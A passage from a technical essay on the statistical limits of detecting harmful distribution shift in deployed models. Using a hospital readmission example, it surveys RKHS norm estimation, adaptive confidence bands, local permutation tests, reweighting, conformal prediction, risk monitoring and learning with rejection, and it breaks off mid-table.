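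The 2025 paper acknowledges that its assumption imposes a prior on the unknown function, which puts the method essentially in a Bayesian setting. It argues that guessing a norm bound in advance also restricts the function, and that the new assumption at least lets the bound adjust as data arrive. This argument is reasonable when the algorithm can keep sampling nearby, but it is weaker for the 34-year-old because no data will arrive at that input.

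### A bump between the samples

The basic objection to estimating the norm is that finite data only limit it from below. Suppose first that there is no noise, and let $\hat f_0$ be the function with the smallest norm that passes through all the data points. Every other function f in the RKHS that fits the data satisfies

$$\|f\|^2 = \|\hat f_0\|^2 + \|f - \hat f_0\|^2.$$

The data determine the first term on the right. The second is the squared norm of a function that equals zero at every sampled input, and it can be arbitrarily large.

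For example, suppose the hospital's readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 after rescaling. The return rate is 20% everywhere except for a triangular spike that reaches 60%. With the kernel min(x, x′), whose squared norm is the integral of the squared slope, a spike of width w has norm $0.8/\sqrt{w}$. A spike of width one hundredth has norm 8, and one of width one millionth has norm 800. The chance that at least one of 1,000 patients has a reading within the narrower spike is 0.1%.

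No finite estimate can be a valid upper bound for every function in the space. Suppose that an estimate $\hat S$ is at least as large as the true norm with probability at least 95%, whatever the function. For any function f and any number b, we can add to f a spike that misses every sampled input and is narrow enough to push the norm above b. The data have the same distribution with or without the spike, so $\hat S$ must also exceed b with probability at least 95% under f. Since b was arbitrary, $\hat S$ must be infinite with probability at least 95%.

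An estimator can avoid this argument only by excluding some functions. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than RKHS membership requires, with a source condition of order above 1/2. The method doesn't require knowing how much smoother. Let h be the largest distance from any input to the nearest sample. Under this assumption, the missing part of the norm, $\|f - \hat f_0\|$, shrinks at least as fast as some power of h. The method computes $\|\hat f_0\|^2$ on denser and denser grids, fits a curve of the form $c - c' h^{b}$, and takes $\sqrt{c}$ as the estimate. A second algorithm uses the same idea to estimate an upper bound.

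The estimates are very accurate when the conditions hold. In 16 cases where Wenzel and colleagues could calculate a finite true norm, the estimated upper bound was never more than about 0.5% too high. It was too low once, by less than 0.002%. But the method used as many as 513 noise-free samples in one dimension and 6,561 in two, and Wenzel and colleagues call its use with finite data partly heuristic. The hospital's outcomes are noisy, and its data have a gap. If a gap is 4 units wide, h cannot fall below 2, however many patients arrive elsewhere.

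### Limits on adaptive confidence bands

Statisticians have studied the closely related problem of building adaptive confidence bands. A confidence band is a set of intervals, one for each input, that together contain the whole unknown function with a stated probability. An adaptive band would be narrow when the function is smooth and wide when it is rough, without anyone specifying the smoothness in advance.

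Let Σ(s) be the class of functions with Hölder smoothness s and Hölder norm at most M. For s between 0 and 1, this means roughly that the function changes by at most $M|x - x'|^s$ between two inputs. Larger values of s also restrict its derivatives. If r < s, then Σ(r) contains Σ(s) as well as rougher functions. The best possible width for a band on Σ(s) shrinks at the rate

$$r_n(s) = \left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{s/(2s+1)}.$$

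Some estimators achieve the best rate of error on both classes without knowing which one contains the function. Mark Low proved in 1997 that confidence bands cannot do the same. Hoffmann and Nickl (2011), in *On adaptive inference and confidence bands*, state his result for an unknown probability density. Call a band honest over Σ(r) if, as n grows, its worst coverage probability over all of Σ(r) stays at or above 1 − α in the limit. For any α < 1, the maximum width $|C_n|$ of every such band satisfies

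$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_{f \in \Sigma(s)} \frac{E_f|C_n|}{r_n(s)} = \infty.$$

A confidence band that remains valid for rougher functions cannot shrink at the best rate for smoother ones. *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands* (2016) notes that this impossibility also applies to intervals for a single input. In regression too, according to *Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* (2013), no confidence interval can adapt its expected length to two Lipschitz classes with different smoothness exponents. Shape assumptions such as monotonicity do permit adaptation.

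Cai and Low show where the limit comes from. Suppose we want an interval for the value f(x), from data with Gaussian noise of size $1/\sqrt{n}$. The interval must contain f(x) with probability at least 1 − α, where α < 1/2, for every f in a large class $\mathcal F$. Then its maximum expected length over a smaller class $\mathcal F_1$ is at least

$$\left(\tfrac12 - \alpha\right)\,\omega\!\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

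Here $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability α, and ω(ε) is the largest possible difference |g(x) − f(x)| between a function f in $\mathcal F_1$ and a function g in $\mathcal F$ that are at most ε apart overall. The proof compares just two functions. If f and g are hard to distinguish using the data, an interval valid for both must often contain both f(x) and g(x).

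At sampled inputs, knowing the smoothness exactly would often narrow the band only modestly. With 1,000 observations, for example, $r_n(1)$ is about 0.19 and $r_n(2)$ about 0.14. By the same reasoning, the interval at an unsampled input x may have to be much wider, because two functions can agree at every sample and still differ at x. If they differ there by t, an interval that is valid for both must contain both values with probability at least 1 − 2α, so its expected length is at least (1 − 2α)t.

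In the worked example, suppose the true response is the bump with norm 1, but the tester wants an interval valid for every response with norm up to 2. At distance ℓ from $x_0$, responses that match the data can differ by 2.75. A 95% interval must therefore have an expected length of at least 2.5, however many samples the tester has at $x_0$. A tester who knew that the norm was at most 1 could shrink the interval almost to zero, but the data at $x_0$ cannot establish that bound.

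### Conditions that restore adaptation

Hoffmann and Nickl asked which functions one must exclude to make adaptive bands possible. Their answer is the functions in Σ(r) that are not in Σ(s) but are hard to tell apart from it. Suppose we keep all of Σ(s), but only those functions in Σ(r) whose largest deviation from every member of Σ(s) is at least $\rho_n$. When M is known, an honest adaptive band exists if and only if $\rho_n$ is at least of order $r_n(r)$, the smallest separation that a test can reliably detect. (The "only if" part requires α < 1/2.)

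Hoffmann and Nickl also show that a "dishonest" adaptive band exists without excluding any functions. Its coverage eventually reaches 1 − α for each fixed function, but the sample size required depends on that function, which is unknown. Tests with only a pointwise asymptotic level have the same weakness. They warn against relying on such a band at a fixed sample size, and add that nobody can reliably estimate the norm bound M without further assumptions.

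Bull (2011), in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, studies such an assumption, called self-similarity. A wavelet expansion splits a function into details of different widths, with details at level j about $2^{-j}$ wide. If the function has smoothness s and norm at most M, no coefficient at level j exceeds $M2^{-j(s+1/2)}$. Self-similarity requires that, for fixed ε and q and every j from some starting level upwards, at least one coefficient between levels j and qj is at least ε times the bound for its level. The broad details, which can be estimated from data, then indicate how rough the fine details are.

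Under this condition, and in a standard model with Gaussian noise, Bull constructs a band that is honest and adaptive for every M and for all smoothness values up to a chosen maximum. The condition is nearly as weak as possible, because if q may grow without limit as j increases, no band can adapt to a continuous range of smoothness values, even if M is known and the band need not be honest. Bull also shows that functions drawn at random in a natural way are self-similar with probability one, for some ε and q.

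The tester still has to choose ε and q. *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity* (Armstrong, 2018) proves that the effect of ε on the width of adaptive bands does not disappear as the sample grows. Letting ε shrink towards zero to avoid the choice makes the bands wider. Self-similarity thus replaces one unknown constant with others, although the new ones may be easier to defend as a convention.

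The hospital faces a further difficulty because Bull's models supply data across the whole range of inputs, and his condition links broad details to fine ones, not one region to another. A return rate could satisfy that condition because of how it behaves at sampled readings and still have an undetected bump in a gap. To help with the 34-year-old, the hospital would have to assume that the response is about as smooth in the gap as outside it. This assumption resembles Pfister and Bühlmann's condition on slopes, and neither can be checked with data from outside the gap.

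### Refuting a bound that is too small

Data can still show that a proposed norm bound S is wrong. Without noise, the norm of $\hat f_0$ is a lower bound on the true norm, so any smaller S is too small. If this lower bound grows without limit as the samples become denser, the function is not in the RKHS, and no S is valid for that kernel.

When outcomes are noisy, the tester must allow a margin for sampling error. Suppose the hospital uses a Gaussian kernel and has two groups of 200 recent patients whose readings are 0.1ℓ apart. In one group 20% returned, and in the other 50% did. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true rates differ by at least 16.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A function with norm S can change by at most about 0.1S over that distance, so the norm must be at least 1.6. This refutes S = 1, so any test that assumed it loses its guarantee, but S = 2 is still possible.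 The hospital could then raise S to 2 or more, but how far to raise it would depend on a judgement about patients it has not seen.

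## Fourth view: test averages, groups and randomised comparisons instead

A hospital can limit its questions to the patients it has seen, which is enough for many decisions. For example, whether to withdraw a model depends mostly on how it performs across the patients who arrive. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, go further and argue that a monitor should ignore changes that do little harm, because unnecessary alarms cause delays and make a system more expensive to run. Some of these easier questions can be tested without a smoothness assumption.

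### Comparing patients within bins

The simplest approach is to divide the readings into bins before looking at the data, then compare the two periods' return rates within each bin. If the hospital uses 20 bins and tests each at the 0.25% level, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, provided each test is valid. A test may not be valid if the inputs shift within its bin.

Suppose one bin covers readings from 4 to 6, and in both periods the return rate climbs steadily from 10% at a reading of 4 to 50% at 6. Reference patients in the bin have an average reading of 4.6, and recent patients an average of 5.4. Their expected return rates are 22% and 38%, although the risk at each reading is the same in both periods. A standard two-proportion test at the 5% level detects a change roughly 40% of the time with 50 patients from each period, and more than 90% of the time with 200. More data makes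 this false alarm more likely because the average return rates in the bin do differ.

Narrower bins limit the difference that a shift inside a bin can produce. If the return rate changes by 20 points per unit, that difference is at most 4 points in a bin 0.2 units wide. But the hospital would have to assume that slope.

Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, work out how narrow the bins must be. Their permutation test shuffles the period labels only within each bin, and it works with any statistic computed from the binned data. If all patients in a bin have the same input, the test's false-alarm rate is at most α at every sample size. If inputs differ within a bin, suppose the return rate and the share of recent patients each change by at most L per unit of reading. Then, with n patients and bins at most h wide, the false-alarm rate exceeds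 α by at most a constant times $\sqrt{n}\,Lh$.

The bins therefore have to get narrower as the data grow. Kim and colleagues show that this is necessary. If the bins shrink too slowly, some local permutation test has a false-alarm rate that comes arbitrarily close to 100% for some response that satisfies the smoothness limit. But bins that are too narrow hold too few patients to detect anything. As a partial remedy, Kim and colleagues propose two sets of bins, shuffling labels within the fine ones and computing the statistic over the coarse ones.

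### Pairing each patient with a neighbour

Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in a paper whose title also begins *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, let the bins depend on the sampled inputs but not on the period labels or the outcomes. In the simplest version, the hospital sorts its patients by their readings, pairs neighbours, and shuffles the period labels only within pairs.

A short calculation shows where false alarms come from. Take a pair in which one patient is recent with probability p and returns with probability q, while the other is recent with probability p′ and returns with probability q′. The pair is informative only if exactly one of the two is recent and exactly one returned. If nothing has changed, period and outcome are independent given the reading. The probability that the recent patient is the one who returned, minus the probability that the reference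 patient is, then equals

$$\{p(1-p') - (1-p)p'\}\{q(1-q') - (1-q)q'\} = (p-p')(q-q').$$

The pair is therefore biased only if the neighbours differ both in their chance of being recent and in their chance of returning. Chen and colleagues prove a bound of the same form. With pairs, the false-alarm rate exceeds α by at most four times the sum of |p − p′||q − q′| over all pairs. A version for bins of any size limits the excess to $4nL^2h^2$ if every bin is at most h wide, so halving h cuts the bound to a quarter.

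Suppose the hospital's 2,000 patients are spread evenly over readings from 1 to 10, and both quantities change by at most 20 points per unit. Neighbours are then about 0.0045 units apart and the bound averages about 0.65 percentage points, so a test at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate of at most about 5.7%. If the patients are instead spread over two inputs, with responses equally steep across each range, neighbours are much farther apart. The bound then exceeds 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although the actual false-alarm rate may be much lower.

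The test loses little power by using such small bins. In a model with normal noise and a weak effect, Chen and colleagues show that pairs retain about 71% of the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test, which knows the distributions exactly. By their formula, bins of ten would retain about 95%. Larger bins can therefore add only limited power, and they increase the risk of false alarms.

The hospital can't replace the limit on slopes by relying on neighbours getting closer as data accumulate. The expected product for a pair of neighbours does shrink to zero for every distribution, but Chen and colleagues prove that it can do so arbitrarily slowly. In the world where the seventh decimal of the reading encodes the outcome, two neighbours with different kinds of seventh decimal have return rates of 0 and 100%, and their chances of being recent differ by 31 points. About a third of all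 pairs are like this, so the bound is useless.

These guarantees assume the period label is random, but the hospital fixed its sample at 1,000 records per period. Lee and colleagues convert fixed samples to the random-label setting by drawing random group sizes and discarding the surplus records. With the setting from their experiments, the hospital would discard 108 of its 2,000 records.

Binning doesn't help with the 34-year-old, because an empty bin has no labels to shuffle. If the hospital widens the bin until it includes other patients, the result applies to those patients.

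### Assigning requests by coin flip

The bias in a pair disappears if p = p′, whatever the return rates are. A tester can arrange this by randomly choosing which system handles each request. Suppose a company runs an old and a new version of a system and flips a fair coin to assign each request to one of them. The null hypothesis is that both versions respond in the same way to every input. Shuffling the version labels across all requests then gives a test with an exact guarantee, for the following reasons.

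1. The coin ignores the requests, so the labels are independent of the inputs.
2. Under the null hypothesis, an outcome has the same distribution given its input whichever version produced it. The labels are therefore independent of the inputs and outcomes taken together.
3. Given the number of requests that each version received, every arrangement of the labels is equally likely. Each shuffled data set is therefore as probable as the real one.
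4. Without ties, the real statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the statistics from all arrangements. It falls in the top 5% with probability at most 5%, and counting ties against rejection preserves this.

For example, suppose eight requests arrive and the coin sends four to each version. The new version fails on all four of its requests, and the old version on none. There are 70 ways to choose which four requests carry the "new" label, and only one gives a result this extreme in this direction, so the p-value is 1/70, or about 1.4%.

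The proof holds however sharply the responses vary with the input, and even if the stream of inputs drifts over time. It also covers any statistic, including one computed only from requests in a region chosen in advance. The earlier problem with bins does not arise, since the coin gives both versions the same distribution of inputs within every bin. The proof does require that each label affect only its own request. It would fail if, for example, the two versions shared a memory and a request to one could change how the other responds later.

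The coin's bias may also depend on the input, as long as the tester knows how. A hospital might send half of its low-risk patients but only a tenth of its high-risk patients to a new discharge programme. It would then redraw each patient's label with those same probabilities instead of shuffling the labels freely. Kim and colleagues describe a wider family of such methods, called model-X, which require knowing the conditional distribution of one variable (here the label) given the input. These tests are valid at every sample size if that distribution is correct. If the tester has to estimate it, estimation error can add false alarms, and the approach may be unsuitable where the distribution is hard to estimate.

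A hospital cannot randomly assign patients to last year or this year, so randomisation does not help with its original question. It can randomly assign them to two discharge programmes that run at the same time, but comparing the programmes would not reveal a change that affects both equally. Randomisation also provides no data on kinds of patients who never arrive.

### Reweighting one sample to match the other

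Where randomisation is impossible, a tester can try to undo the shift in inputs afterwards. Lee and colleagues use the fact that, if the responses are unchanged, the joint densities in the two samples differ only by a factor that depends on the input:

$$f^{(1)}(x,y) = r(x)\, f^{(2)}(x,y), \qquad r(x) = \frac{f^{(1)}(x)}{f^{(2)}(x)}.$$

The factor r(x) is the density ratio of the inputs. Weighting each record in the second sample by r(x) makes the two samples comparable, and any remaining difference beyond chance suggests a change in the responses. In the earlier example with two age bands, younger patients made up 80% of the reference sample and 40% of the recent one, so their weight is 2. Older patients went from 20% to 60%, so their weight is 1/3.

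| | Recent | Weight | Recent, reweighted | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, returned | 40 | 2 | 80 | 80 |
| Under 65, did not return | 360 | 2 | 720 | 720 |
| 65 and over, returned | 180 | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 65 and over, did not return | 420 | 1/3 | 140 | 140 |

The reweighted counts match the reference counts exactly, so the false alarm disappears.

With continuous inputs, the tester has to estimate the ratio of input densities. Lee and colleagues estimate it on one part of the data (80% in their experiments) and run the comparison on the rest. One version of their test trains a classifier to tell which sample a record came from. If the responses are unchanged, the classifier's accuracy after weighting differs from 50% only by chance. Another version uses a kernel distance between the weighted samples. Both versions have their stated level only in the limit of large samples,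 and only if the error in the estimated ratio shrinks fast enough. Estimating the ratio well also requires a smoothness assumption, though about which patients arrive rather than how they fare.

The method also requires overlap, meaning that the two input distributions have the same support. If some recent patients have readings that no reference patient could have, those recent patients get a weight of zero and don't affect the result. If some reference patients have readings that no recent patient could have, no finite weight can make up for the missing recent patients.

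Overlap can hold in principle but be too weak in practice. In one simulation, Lee and colleagues used ten normally distributed inputs and shifted four of their means by one standard deviation. The supports were identical, but the ratio had no upper limit. At the largest sample size, 2,000, the classifier test detected a shift in the response in 9% of runs. When they confined the inputs to a small cube, which keeps the ratio bounded, the test detected the same shift in 99% of runs. The first detection rate was probably low because a few records carried most of the weight. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 records with the first set of weights hold about as much information as 18 unweighted ones.

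Poor estimates of the ratio can also cause false alarms. On a superconductor dataset with 81 features, several of the tests had false alarm rates above their 5% level when they used a linear model for the ratio. A more flexible model lowered these rates considerably.

### Prediction sets that are right on average

Conformal prediction is another way to get guarantees without assuming smoothness. It produces a set of outcomes that should contain the true one with a stated probability, such as 95%. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the steps for a numerical outcome. One fits any model to half of the data, computes the size of its errors on the other half, and sorts these errors. With 99 errors and a target of 95%, the interval for a new patient extends on either side of the prediction by the 95th smallest error. If the new patient comes from the same distribution, the new error is equally likely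 to have any rank among the 100, so the interval contains the outcome with probability at least 95%. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model gives wide intervals.

The 95% guarantee is an average over patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. If 5% of patients are under 25, the predictions could be wrong for all of them and still meet the guarantee, as long as they are right for everyone else.

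With continuous inputs, no method can guarantee 95% coverage at each input x without assumptions, unless its intervals have infinite expected length. The reason is much the same as for the failure of pointwise tests. Suppose that patients within a tiny radius of x always had the outcome y. The data would almost certainly contain nobody within that radius, so the method would behave as it did before the change. But the guarantee must hold after the change too, so the interval at x must contain y with probability of about 95% in both cases. This is true for every real number y, so the interval has infinite expected length. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for inference about the mean or median response at an input.

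Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee of at least 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction δ of patients. A trivial solution is to miss at most a fraction αδ of all outcomes. Even if all the misses fall in one such subgroup, the method then misses at most a fraction α there. For α = 5% and δ = 10%, the hospital would need intervals with 99.5% coverage overall. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can meet the guarantee with intervals of essentially shorter expected length.

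The trivial solution is impractical for rare subgroups. To protect every subgroup that makes up 0.1% of patients, overall coverage would have to be 99.995%. The conformal recipe above would then give an infinite interval unless the half of the data used to measure errors included at least 19,999 patients.

Guarantees become practical when the tester chooses the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues suggest groups of similar patients, such as those within some distance of a given point, and show that how practical the guarantees are depends on how complex the collection of groups is. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives a randomised method with exact coverage over any finite collection of groups, even if they overlap, with no assumptions about the distribution of the data. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends coverage to overlapping groups defined by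 inputs and outcomes together.

The hospital could also use such sets to monitor for change, by building them from reference patients and treating an excess of misses among recent patients in a group as a warning sign. A shift in inputs could also cause an excess, so the sets should allow for the shifts that the hospital expects. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) handles the case in which only the proportions of known groups change, provided that each group is large enough to appear in the data with high probability, but the guarantee within each group still holds only on average.

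### Watching a deployed model's average loss

Averages are easier to monitor than responses at particular inputs. In the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the user chooses a loss, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, and a tolerance ε. The risk is the expected loss. The null hypothesis is that the risk after deployment, $R_T$, is no more than ε above the risk on the original data, $R_S$. The test has three steps.

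1. Compute an upper confidence bound U on the original risk from a labelled sample.
2. After each new labelled case, compute a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the current risk, using a method whose bounds all hold together with the stated probability.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

If all the bounds hold and the null hypothesis is true, then $L_t \le R_T \le R_S + \varepsilon \le U + \varepsilon$, so there is no alarm. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most the chance that some bound fails, which the user can set to 5% in total. The theorem requires a bounded loss and independent cases, but it does not restrict how the response varies with the input.

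Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the method on images of handwritten digits, feeding a network 50 images at a time and allowing its error rate to rise by 10 percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently push the error rate past that tolerance. Moving the digits within the frame did, although that change looks the least harmful to a person. In a second experiment, they monitored prediction sets for photographs, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points of coverage. Only the thickest of three levels of added fog was consistently harmful. A test for any change in the inputs could have raised an alarm in the harmless cases too.

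The method needs true labels, though they may arrive late. For the hospital, each one takes up to 30 days.

If the data keep drifting, the test tracks the running risk, which averages the expected loss over all cases so far. The test is therefore slow to react when performance worsens after a long good period. Suppose the error rate holds steady for 10,000 cases and then jumps by 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the running risk does not cross the threshold until another 10,000 cases have passed. One can instead start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of them rejects. But this guarantees only that a false alarm takes at least 1/δ cases on average, where δ is each test's error probability. With δ at 5%, that is only 20 cases, so δ has to be much smaller.

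Later work addresses the same question with better methods. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proposes a detector whose expected delay shrinks as the change raises the loss more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) again tests whether the average risk so far has risen too far above the original risk. It controls the false-alarm rate and aims to reduce the average time to detection.

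Some methods average the change in the response, not the loss. Nie and Nicolae (2022), in *Detection and Localization of Changes in Conditional Distributions*, consider a change at an unknown date. For each candidate date, they estimate the response before and after it and average the squared difference over the observed inputs. They estimate that the change happened on the date with the largest rescaled average. Their method assumes that the input distribution stays the same and that the response varies smoothly with the input. Like other averages, theirs gives the most weight to the most common inputs.

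### A severe failure on one patient in a thousand

Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for every kind of patient. It then starts to fail on every patient of one kind, who make up 0.1% of arrivals. The overall error rate rises to 5.095%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the null hypothesis of Podkopaev and Ramdas is still true, so their test should not raise an alarm. Even with no tolerance, and with the old error rate known exactly, an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 325,000 labelled patients for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

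If the hospital had named this group in advance, it could have raised an alarm when the model failed on the first two such patients, after about 2,000 arrivals. With an error rate of 5%, two failures in a row would happen by chance only once in 400 times. Even if the hospital had listed 1,000 groups of this size and divided the 5% level equally among them, four failures in a row would have been enough, after about 4,000 arrivals.

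Groups therefore reveal rare failures far better than averages do, but only if someone thinks of the right group beforehand and patients in it arrive. Patients like the 34-year-old never appear in the data, so a change in their risk would not move the average, and a group made up only of such patients would never yield a label.

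## Fifth view: flag unfamiliar inputs and decline to judge them

When a monitor has no data on patients like the 34-year-old, it can report "no verdict" instead of "no change". The hospital could then send such a patient to a clinician. To decide when to report "no verdict" for a single input, the monitor needs a criterion for whether the data determine the answer.

### Keeping every rule that fits the data

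Suppose for now that chance plays no part, and a patient returns exactly when the kidney reading is at or above some unknown threshold. In the hospital's data, the highest reading of a patient who did not return is 4.2, and the lowest reading of one who did is 5.1. Every threshold between these values fits the data. All of these thresholds predict no return for readings up to 4.2 and a return for readings of 5.1 or above, so the monitor can answer there without risk of error. They disagree about readings in between, so the monitor should abstain on those.

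It would rarely have to decline to judge a new patient from the same source as the sample. With 1,000 sampled patients and one new one, the new patient falls into the gap only if they are the closest of the 1,001 to the true threshold on their side. At most two patients fit that description, and the new one is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so the probability is at most 0.2%.

Whether the monitor answers here does not depend directly on an input's distance from the data. Even if the highest sampled reading is 6, the monitor answers at a reading of 10, because every threshold that fits the data predicts a return there. Suppose instead that patients return when their reading lies between two unknown limits. If the patient with a reading of 6 returned, the upper limit could be anywhere above 6, so the monitor must abstain at 10. The class of rules acts as a prior set and determines which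 unsampled inputs get an answer.

### Rejecting single inputs

With a richer class of rules, abstaining wherever the rules disagree can mean abstaining almost everywhere. Suppose patients return only if their reading falls within some interval, and no sampled patient returned. A tiny interval around any unsampled reading then fits the data, so the rules disagree there. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by also using the unlabeled new inputs. The true interval must lie in a gap between sampled readings, so a learner that tolerates k errors can abstain in every gap that contains more than k new inputs and predict "does not return" everywhere else.

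Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of yes-or-no rules:

1. Fit a rule h to the labelled training data.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on all the training inputs, find the one that disagrees with h on the most new inputs not yet rejected.
3. If it disagrees on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, reject every input where the two rules differ and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

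The true rule fits the training data, so it is always a candidate in step 2. Therefore, when the algorithm stops, at most a fraction ε of the new inputs are both accepted and misclassified by h. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this setting PQ learning, where P is the distribution of training inputs and Q that of new inputs. Given n inputs from each, and with ε set to the value ε\* below, Rejectron satisfies two bounds with probability at least 1 − δ. It accepts and misclassifies an input from Q with probability at most 2ε\*, and it rejects an input from P with probability at most ε\*, where

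$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how complex the class is and equals 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals. The algorithm has no fixed limit on how much of Q it rejects, because all of Q might be unfamiliar.

The guarantee needs a lot of data. For the class of thresholds, at 95% confidence, 1,000 inputs of each kind give an ε\* of 29% and an error bound of 59%, which is almost useless. With 100,000 of each, the bounds are 6.3% for errors and 3.2% for rejections. A better algorithm would not help much in general, because for some classes no learner can make errors and rejections shrink faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$. Without a shift, the standard rate is about d/n.

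The guarantee also doesn't protect the 34-year-old. If there are 1,000 new patients, a wrong prediction for this one adds 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, well below ε\*. Rejectron would reject a large cluster of such patients if a rule that fits the training data predicted differently from h on them, but it may accept a single one and get the answer wrong.

Noise makes matters worse, because if the best available rule is wrong on a fraction η of cases in both distributions, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and rejection rate are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. When η is 2%, this limit is already 5%, and the hospital's outcomes are much noisier than that.

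Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on images of eight handwritten lower-case letters. In one test set, half the images were barely altered copies of a few images that the classifier had misclassified. SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to abstain without seeing the new inputs, rejected 24% of this set and had an error rate of 77%. With a suitable cutoff, a model trained to distinguish new images from training images kept both errors and unnecessary rejections low. Any method that fixes its rejections in advance has SelectiveNet's problem, because an adversary can submit unlimited copies of one input that the method accepts and misclassifies.

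### Rejecting a whole batch

Rejectron relies on finding the best-fitting rule in a class, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, find faster algorithms by letting the learner reject the new inputs as a whole. Their model is known as TDS learning. The learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs, and must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

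- **Soundness:** if it accepts, its rule has an error rate of at most ε on the new distribution.
- **Completeness:** if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Without the second condition, a learner could simply reject everything.

One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of products of measurements, such as the average of age times kidney reading. If any moment has changed too much, the algorithm rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as its prediction. This works for classes in which every rule can be closely sandwiched between two polynomials. The squared gap between the two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the gap is small on the training inputs and the moments match, the gap is small on the new inputs too.

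The computation required rises steeply with the number of measurements. With 100 measurements, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree four. The guarantees also assume that the training inputs follow a particular distribution, such as a normal one, though they assume nothing about the new inputs. Some classes of rules remain hard to learn even with the option to reject. If the rule is an arbitrary convex set in D dimensions, ordinary learning takes time of roughly $2^{\sqrt{D}}$, but any TDS learner needs time exponential in D.

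Four papers from 2025 and 2026 extend these results:

- *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first efficient TDS algorithms for predicting numerical outcomes with broad classes of neural networks.
- Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, speed up PQ learning. For rules made of s alternative lists of conditions on D yes-or-no measurements, the exponent of D falls from about $\sqrt{s}$ to about $(\log s)^2$. Their filter repeatedly finds a region that is much more common among the new inputs than in training, and rejects it.
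- *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies the Rejectron idea to an agent that imitates an expert, so that it stops when its environment starts to behave differently.
- Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that, without assumptions on the training inputs, rejecting batches is computationally as hard as rejecting single inputs.

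The proof of this equivalence turns a batch learner into one that rejects single inputs. A learner that rejects a batch of m inputs has in effect distinguished it from training data. If we replace the training inputs in a batch with new inputs one at a time, at least one of the m replacements must noticeably change the probability of rejection. That gives a weak test for single inputs, whose advantage over guessing is of order 1/m. Klivans, Patel and colleagues strengthen it by dividing the inputs into regions until, in each region, either the learner accepts or nearly all the inputs come from one source. They reject the regions where nearly all the inputs are new.

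The equivalence implies that TDS learning is probably intractable for simple linear rules without some assumption about the training inputs. The same paper gives a way to avoid this problem when the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before seeing the new ones. An auditor of a software system can request such labels, but the hospital cannot.

### Monitors that look for disagreement

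These algorithms come with proofs but are hard to run on large models. Practical monitors borrow their central idea and look for models that agree on the old data but disagree on the new data. This approach needs no labels and, like tests of average loss, can avoid alarms about harmless changes in the inputs, such as those that *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports for a medical model.

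*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces a monitor called the Detectron, which takes a deployed classifier and a small batch of unlabelled inputs.

1. Train a second classifier to match the training labels but to disagree with the deployed one on the batch. The weights are set so that one more correct training label counts for more than disagreement on the entire batch.
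2. Remove the inputs on which the two disagree, and train another classifier on the rest. Use at most five such classifiers.
3. Record the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagreed.
4. Do the same for 100 batches from the original source, and raise an alarm if the new batch's share is above the 95th percentile of theirs.

A variant uses the entropy of the classifiers' combined predictions, which measures how uncertain they are, instead of the rate of disagreement.

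The Detectron needs the training data after deployment and has to train new models for every batch. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, D3M, that avoids both. D3M gives the deployed network a final layer that represents uncertainty about its own weights. It draws many alternative sets of predictions from this layer and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's usual predictions. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rates for batches from the original source.

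The two papers report how often each monitor detected three real shifts that lower accuracy. Each cell gives the rates for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs.

| Shift | Best earlier method, 5% level | Detectron with entropy, 5% level | D3M, 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|
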